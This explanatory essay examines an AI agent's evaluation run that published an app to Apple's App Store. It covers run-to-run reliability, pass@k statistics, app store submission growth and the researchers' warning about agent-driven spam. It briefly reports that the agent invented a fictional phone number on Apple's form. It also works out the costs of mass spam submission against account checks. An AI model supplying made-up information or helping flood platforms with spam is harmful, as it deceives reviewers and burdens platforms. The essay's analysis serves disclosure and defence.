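Even if one agent succeeds in all three of its runs and another fails in all three, *p* = 0.1, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With four runs each, the same pattern gives 0.03. Real differences between agents are usually smaller than that. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90 and 60 percent, evaluators would need between 30 and 40 runs of each agent, depending on the statistical test. At the app run's cost of about $1,000, this comes to at least $60,000.

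A single agent's results can vary widely between runs. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the best runs but went bankrupt in its other two, so a single run could have made it look like either a leading model or a very weak one.

Some of the variation also comes from the choice of task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods for measuring how dependable AI systems are, warns that an agent may look better only because it happens to suit the task. An agent good at reading screenshots might outperform others on Apple's forms but do worse than them on a task done entirely through the command line. A hundred runs of the breathing app wouldn't reveal this, but a few runs on each of several tasks might.

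### Many cheap attempts

For someone who can tolerate failed attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, which researchers call pass@k, matters more than the chance of succeeding on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time needs 14 attempts for about an even chance of success. The average number of attempts needed is higher, at 20, because an unlucky streak can be very long. The CRUX agent spent $25 on building and submitting its app. At $25 an attempt, the expected cost per published app is $25 ÷ 0.05 = $500.

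| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for at least an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Expected cost per success at $25 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 119 | $1,000 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | $500 |
| 25% | 3 | 11 | $100 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | $50 |
| 90% | 1 | 2 | $28 |

The top row uses the lowest success rate that is still plausible after the CRUX run. Even at that rate, a published app would cost only about $1,000 in model fees for building and submission. A single run can therefore suggest that success is affordable for anyone willing to keep trying, even if it barely narrows the estimate of the agent's reliability.

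The $25 doesn't include the cost of waiting for Apple's reply. If every attempt cost as much as the whole CRUX run, one approved app would cost nearly $20,000 at a 5 percent success rate, so the conclusion depends heavily on monitoring Apple's reply cheaply. The figures also leave out the burden on other people. At that success rate, Apple's reviewers might have to reject 19 apps for each one they approve.

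Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing a best-case result, where feasible, with either pass@k for a large number of attempts or successes per dollar. Their own single run gives a cost but can't give either measure.

### Why attempts aren't independent

The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but real attempts share a model, a scaffold, an account and often the same instructions, so they can fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent succeeds whenever its developer account works, but 19 in 20 accounts have a hidden fault that blocks every submission. With a randomly chosen account, the agent has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts with that account is also 5 percent, but the formula gives 51 percent.

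Attempts can also affect one another directly. Apple lists the guidelines that a rejected app failed to meet, so an agent that reads the list may do better next time. But Apple's reviewers may become suspicious of the tenth similar app from one developer. In AISI's hacking tests, later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left on the internet.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by starting each attempt from a clean copy of the machine and varying the app and the wording of the task. They should also report the results in the order the attempts ran. Ten failures followed by ten successes suggest that something changed halfway through, and readers couldn't see that from a 50 percent success rate alone.

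### Reliability is a separate quantity

A spammer might need only one success in 20 attempts, but a company that relies on an agent to publish its updates needs it to succeed nearly every time. The relevant measure for the company is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which researchers write as pass^k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this chance is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time then has a 28 percent chance of publishing 12 monthly updates without a failure.

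Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to measure reliability separately from average success. They assess whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with faults and small changes (robustness), and can identify when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), as well as how much harm it does when it breaks the rules (safety). They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

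Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how consistency differs from average success. For each task, they run the agent several times and calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that both succeed in 60 percent of runs can therefore score very differently. An agent that always completes the same 60 percent of tasks scores 1, and its users can learn which tasks not to give it. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.04, and its users can't predict which runs will fail.

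With only one run, *p* has to be 0 or 1, so the formula always gives a perfect score and can't detect inconsistency. Even with five runs, it slightly overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model made five attempts at each task in GAIA, which tests general assistance, and at each of 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency, so an agent that could do a task often failed when it tried again. The models tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models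 were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Most of the models coped well with technical faults such as a tool that timed out, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. A single run uses only one wording, so the agent might have failed or needed less help if the CRUX team had phrased the task differently.

The newest models broke rules less often, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

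Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways, so reliability needs to be measured separately. Agents may become more reliable as they become more capable, and one that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent, but the same paper notes that current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks. This seems right for tasks as long as the app task, where many steps can go wrong.

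The study's two benchmarks consist of fairly short tasks, so they may be a poor guide to ten days of work, and each was run with only one scaffold. Where possible, the researchers also turned off the randomness in the models' output, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The study doesn't include models released since the middle of 2026. The later version is the better one to cite because it corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation in an early preprint.

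The cost of a run can be as hard to predict as its success. Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of text and computing an agent used often varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA. The $991 cost of the app also comes from a single run, and it would have been much higher if the agent hadn't happened to find a cheaper way to check for Apple's reply.

### What more runs can't fix

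More runs narrow the confidence interval around a success rate, but the rate may apply only to the task tested, at the time it was tested. Fifty successful attempts to publish a breathing app would show that the agent is very good at that task, but little about whether it could publish an app with user accounts, payments or medical claims, which requires different forms and may attract more objections. For a claim about simple apps in general, one attempt at each of 20 different apps is more useful than 20 attempts at the same one.

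The test conditions also change over time, since Apple can revise its rules, redesign its forms or hire more reviewers. If a newer model succeeds next year without help, the model may have improved or the process may have become easier. If it fails, Apple may have become stricter.

A harder problem is that answers accumulate on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent may solve a task because it is competent or because it found a solution online, and that the supply of hints keeps growing. They added to that supply by publishing their account and the full logs of the app run. A later agent could read where the earlier agent found the missing key and how often it needed to check for Apple's reply. These records let other people verify the original result, but they also make a later test easier to pass.

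Evaluators can partly correct for these changes by running the old agent again alongside the new one. If Claude Opus 4.6 and a newer model attempt the same task in the same week, they face the same rules and can read the same web pages. With enough runs, a difference in their results is better evidence of a difference between the models. This works only while the developer still offers the old model. It would also help to block access to the CRUX logs and check the logs of the new runs for visits to copies, although a newer model may have read the CRUX logs during training.

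Someone who already uses an agent needs to test how it handles these changes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations regularly to find out whether an agent still works as its surroundings change. A company that publishes apps, for example, needs to know whether its agent can handle the current forms.

### Has anyone repeated the app run?

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the app run, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a later model. In May, Princeton reported that CRUX had completed several experiments, including the app task, but did not mention a second attempt at it. CRUX's August evaluation tested newer models, but on research questions.

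Later models would probably succeed too, since several score far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Vibe Code Bench. But that benchmark doesn't include Apple's forms or a week of waiting, and the CRUX agent's clearest failures, losing a credential and inventing a phone number, weren't programming errors. Nobody has published evidence on whether newer agents avoid those mistakes on this task.

Each full run sends another app to Apple's reviewers, which is a greater obstacle to repeating the original run than model fees are. Evaluators would need apps that somebody wants to publish, or Apple's cooperation. Model fees don't explain why the run hasn't been repeated. With hourly checks at the agent's later, cheaper rate, a run with a ten-day review would cost about $85, so ten runs would cost less than the original one.

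Evaluators could test most of the work by running rehearsals that stop before submission. If 20 rehearsals all succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate on that part of the task would have a lower limit of 83 percent.

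## Whether the warning to app stores was borne out

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the app run four weeks before publishing it. They borrowed this practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the company first so that it has time to fix it. Here there was no flaw to fix, because the agent had passed the ordinary submission process. The researchers warned that "spammers could soon submit thousands of apps" using agents, and that app stores should prepare.

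### What a thousand apps would cost

The warning rests on an argument about cost. A spammer would have to set up the agent only once, for about $50 in model fees, and could then build and submit each app for about $25. A thousand apps would cost about $25,050, or $25.05 each. A spammer could avoid most of the cost of waiting for Apple's reply by checking for it less often.

This calculation leaves out Apple's defences, such as the membership fee and identity check for each developer account. The CRUX run submitted one app from one account, so it provides no evidence of how many apps an account could submit before Apple closed it, or what share of them Apple would approve. If an account costs *A* dollars and lasts for *n* submissions, and Apple approves a share *p* of them, each published app costs (25 + *A*/*n*) ÷ *p*. The table uses the $99 membership fee for *A*.

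| Submissions before Apple closes the account | All approved | Half approved | One in ten approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $26 | $52 | $260 |
| 5 | $45 | $90 | $448 |
| 1 | $124 | $248 | $1,240 |

A spammer would also need new identities. If each one cost $500 (an invented figure), an account lasted five submissions and Apple approved half of them, the cost per published app would rise from $90 to $290. Identity checks and account closures could therefore matter more than the price of the model.

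Webtekno's *Apple'dan App Store'da Yapay Zekâ ile Sahte Çıplak Görüntü Üreten Uygulamalara Yasak* reports Apple's statement that in the previous year it removed 193,000 developer accounts and blocked more than 150,000 apps for fraud or abuse. These figures suggest that many abusers manage to open an account, but they don't include the overall rejection rate needed for the calculation.

The argument also depends on spammers having a reason to publish apps that hardly anyone will use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. A spammer could still profit if a few successful apps paid for the rest, or if an app defrauded the few people who downloaded it. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, sees such fraud as the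 real danger. According to Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store*, he thinks a store with unlimited shelf space can tolerate low-effort apps, but that a flood of them makes it easier to slip something harmful past reviewers.

### More apps and longer waits

The number of new apps released each year has grown quickly since 2023. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counted 424,000 in 2023, the fewest since 2012, then 448,000 in 2024 and 557,000 in 2025. Gizmodo's *Apple App Store Experiences Surge in New Apps Amid Vibe Coding Boom* reports 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. (Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI in plain language.) Digital Trends cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, about as many as in all of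 2025.

At that pace, the number of new apps in 2026 would pass the 2016 peak of about 890,000. In April, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the rate was still much lower than at that peak, which is no longer true.

MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* advises strong skepticism about estimates from firms like Appfigures. But Demirer and colleagues found similar growth in their own data, with new iPhone apps rising from 30,000–50,000 a month before the surge to about 100,000 in April 2026.

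The 84 percent is a rise in new apps, though news reports often describe it as a rise in submissions. Submissions also include updates, repeat attempts and apps that Apple rejects. Bug.hr's *'Vibe' kodiranje zagušilo App Store* reported a record 200,000 submissions a week in March 2026. In October, Apple gave an average of 378,000 a week over the previous 12 weeks, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). That would be an increase of 89 percent in about seven months, but the two figures may not count the same thing. Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, cites a statement at Apple's June conference that developers were submitting over 1,000 apps an hour, which comes to only 168,000 a week.

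Developers and Apple disagree about the effect on review times. In March, developers reported waits of three days to a week, and by October some studios reported waits of several weeks. One studio had five apps that had waited over a week for Apple, although Google had approved all five within 24 hours. Apple says reviews take 1.5 days on average, and 14 hours for minor updates.

Both could be right, because Apple now gives priority to updates. If nine in ten submissions were minor updates that took 14 hours each, the rest would have to average nearly ten days for the overall average to be 1.5 days. Apple hasn't published a separate average for new apps, and the studios that complained were anonymous and chose to come forward, so nobody outside Apple knows how long a typical new app waits.

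The timing weakens the claim that the warning was early. Apple was already dealing with record numbers of submissions when it received the notice in March 2026, the month before the team's essay came out. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that coding agents seemed to have already slowed reviews. They added evidence that an agent could, with very little help, produce an app that Apple would approve.

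### Where the 180 percent comes from

Demirer and colleagues also reported a figure of 180 percent, which is easy to mistake for growth in apps. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI coding tool with a similar developer a year earlier. They then added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended.

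| What they counted on GitHub | Increase with all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The 180 percent therefore measures coding activity, not app releases. The 30 percent isn't an app store figure either, because a GitHub release is a published version of a project that may never go to an app store. A September article by MIT Sloan, which drew wider attention to the May 2026 paper, correctly gives 180 percent for coding activity.

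Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to the work people still do after code is committed, such as reviewing it and preparing a launch. If AI speeds up only the coding, these later steps limit the final output. The CRUX agent did many of those later steps itself. If agents like it became common, releases should start to catch up with commits.

However, the study can't show whether this is happening. The unattended agents it covered couldn't release a project themselves, so the 30 percent includes nothing from them. The study also follows people who were already active on GitHub, while the App Store's growth includes first-time developers. This may be one reason the number of new apps has risen by much more than 30 percent.

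The paper's findings on downloads come from separate app store data. Demirer and colleagues added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months. On both the App Store and Google Play, the total was roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them. We would expect low use from spam, but also from thousands of beginners publishing their first app.

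### People using AI and agents working alone

Most of the reported growth seems to come from people who use AI to write apps. Digital Trends describes a Chicago engineer who had never made an app. He spent seven weeks building his first one and preparing it for the store, and about a week on his second, which 20,000 people downloaded. He chose what to build and published each app himself. The CRUX agent did nearly all of this work in 45 minutes, but a count of new apps doesn't distinguish his apps from the agent's.

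No public data separate apps that agents built and submitted on their own from apps that people made with an agent's help. Demirer and colleagues could see when an app first appeared and how much people used it, but not who built or submitted it. On GitHub, the coding agent Claude Code often signs its commits, and by early 2026 more than 5 percent of public commits had its signature. App Store pages have no such signature. Even a signature would show only that an agent wrote some of the code, and the developer might still have checked every screen before submitting the app.

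The totals are also too large to reveal the kind of spam the team warned about. If agents submitted 5,000 apps in one week, they would account for 1.3 percent of Apple's 378,000 weekly submissions. Raising the total by 10 percent would take 37,800 extra submissions a week, which would cost about $945,000 if each was a new app. A single spammer is unlikely to have caused the surge. Thousands of people each running an agent could have, but their submissions would be hard to distinguish from those of people vibe coding.

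Google Play offers a rough comparison, since agents can write Android apps too. After years of decline, new apps there rose from about 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month by mid-2026, a much smaller increase than Apple's. Google's testing rule for new personal accounts may have held the number down, because an agent can't easily supply the testers. Google also removes more apps than the other stores, so its figures are harder to interpret.

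### How the stores responded

In March 2026, Apple blocked updates to some apps that let people generate other apps. News coverage treated this as part of a fight against vibe coding, but *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%* (Small, 2026) reports Apple's explanation that it has no rule against such tools and instead forbids all apps from downloading and running code that changes what the app does after review. This rule applies to apps that contain a coding agent and doesn't affect an agent that builds an ordinary app on a Mac and submits it.

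Apple's later changes are more relevant to apps made by agents, although none of them mentions who or what made an app.

| Change | What it covers | Effect on a spammer using agents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 guidelines | Copies of existing types of app, and apps that attract no users in crowded categories | Apple may reject or remove the apps, and expel developers who keep submitting them |
| October 2026 guidelines | Sexual images of real people made without consent, and features hidden during review | Only matters if the apps do these things |
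| Changes to review, described in October 2026 | More automation, stronger abuse detection, and limits on resubmitting an app with the same faults | Makes repeated attempts harder |

The June change most directly targets the economics of spam. *Apple tightens App Store rules against apps that ‘do not add value’* (Mendes, 2026) reports the new wording, and Asianet Newsable's *Apple Tightens App Store Rules* gives simple timers and wallpaper apps as examples of what Apple no longer wants. If Apple expels developers after a few such apps, each account lasts for fewer submissions and each published app costs more. A plain breathing app could also be harder to publish now than it was in the spring, so repeating the CRUX run may be a harder test for an agent.

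The October guidelines deal with a different danger. Cybernews' *Apple tightens App Store rules to keep AI nudification apps out* describes apps that hide banned features during review and reveal them after approval. A spammer could have an agent build such an app, but a person could also build one without AI.

Stricter filtering also harms honest developers. One small studio told Mobilegamer.biz that it had received seemingly automated rejections based on mistakes, and that Apple had flagged its games as spam because of generic features.

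Google's testing rule dates from 2023, long before the CRUX run, so it can't be a response to the warning. Developers who complained about Apple said Google's review times had hardly changed. There is no public evidence that the team's notice influenced Apple either. Apple had enough reason to act because of its own review queue, and it says it holds every app to the same standards "regardless of how it's built."

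### What would confirm or refute the warning

By October 2026, large numbers of new apps had reached the App Store, but nobody had shown that agents working alone were responsible for a significant share of them. The warning is hard to test because the team wrote only that spammers "could soon" do something, which remains true even if none of them tries.

A testable version of the warning would include a number and a date. For example, the team could have predicted that by April 2027, agents would have submitted at least 1,000 apps to Apple without a person looking at them first. Apple, or investigators with access to its records, could confirm the prediction by finding that many, or refute it if a thorough search found far fewer.

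Investigators would do better to start with accounts that submit many apps, and with groups of accounts whose apps share code or privacy policies, than to rely on a random sample of submissions. If they examined 3,000 at random and found none from an unattended agent, the true share could still be as high as 0.1 percent. At 378,000 submissions a week, that is 378 a week, or nearly 20,000 a year.

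Anyone checking the warning should also count submissions that Apple blocked. If agents submit 10,000 apps and Apple blocks all but 50, counting only the published apps would make the warning look wrong, when Apple was actually well prepared.

### What to give the platform

A notice is most useful if the platform can find the run in its records, so evaluators should provide the account, the app's identifier, the time of each submission, the method of upload and the full log. Apple could then check whether its abuse detection had flagged anything unusual about the CRUX agent, and look for other accounts that behave the same way.

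The notice should list what the agent got past and what stopped it. Apple's form accepted the fictional phone number, although software could easily detect it. Two-factor prompts did require a person, so Apple would know not to weaken them. The evaluators should also say what they didn't test, which here includes a second app from the same account, a rejection, and opening an account without a real person's identity.

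The notice should list separate costs for set-up, each further app and waiting, because a platform that saw only the $1,000 total might conclude that spam was too expensive to worry about. It should also include the dated prediction and a request that the platform report the count when that date arrives.

Four weeks is probably enough time for an app store to start rejecting fictional phone numbers, but not to hire and train reviewers. If the fix will take months, evaluators can publish the result on schedule and withhold details that would mainly help spammers, such as a ready-made configuration for the agent.
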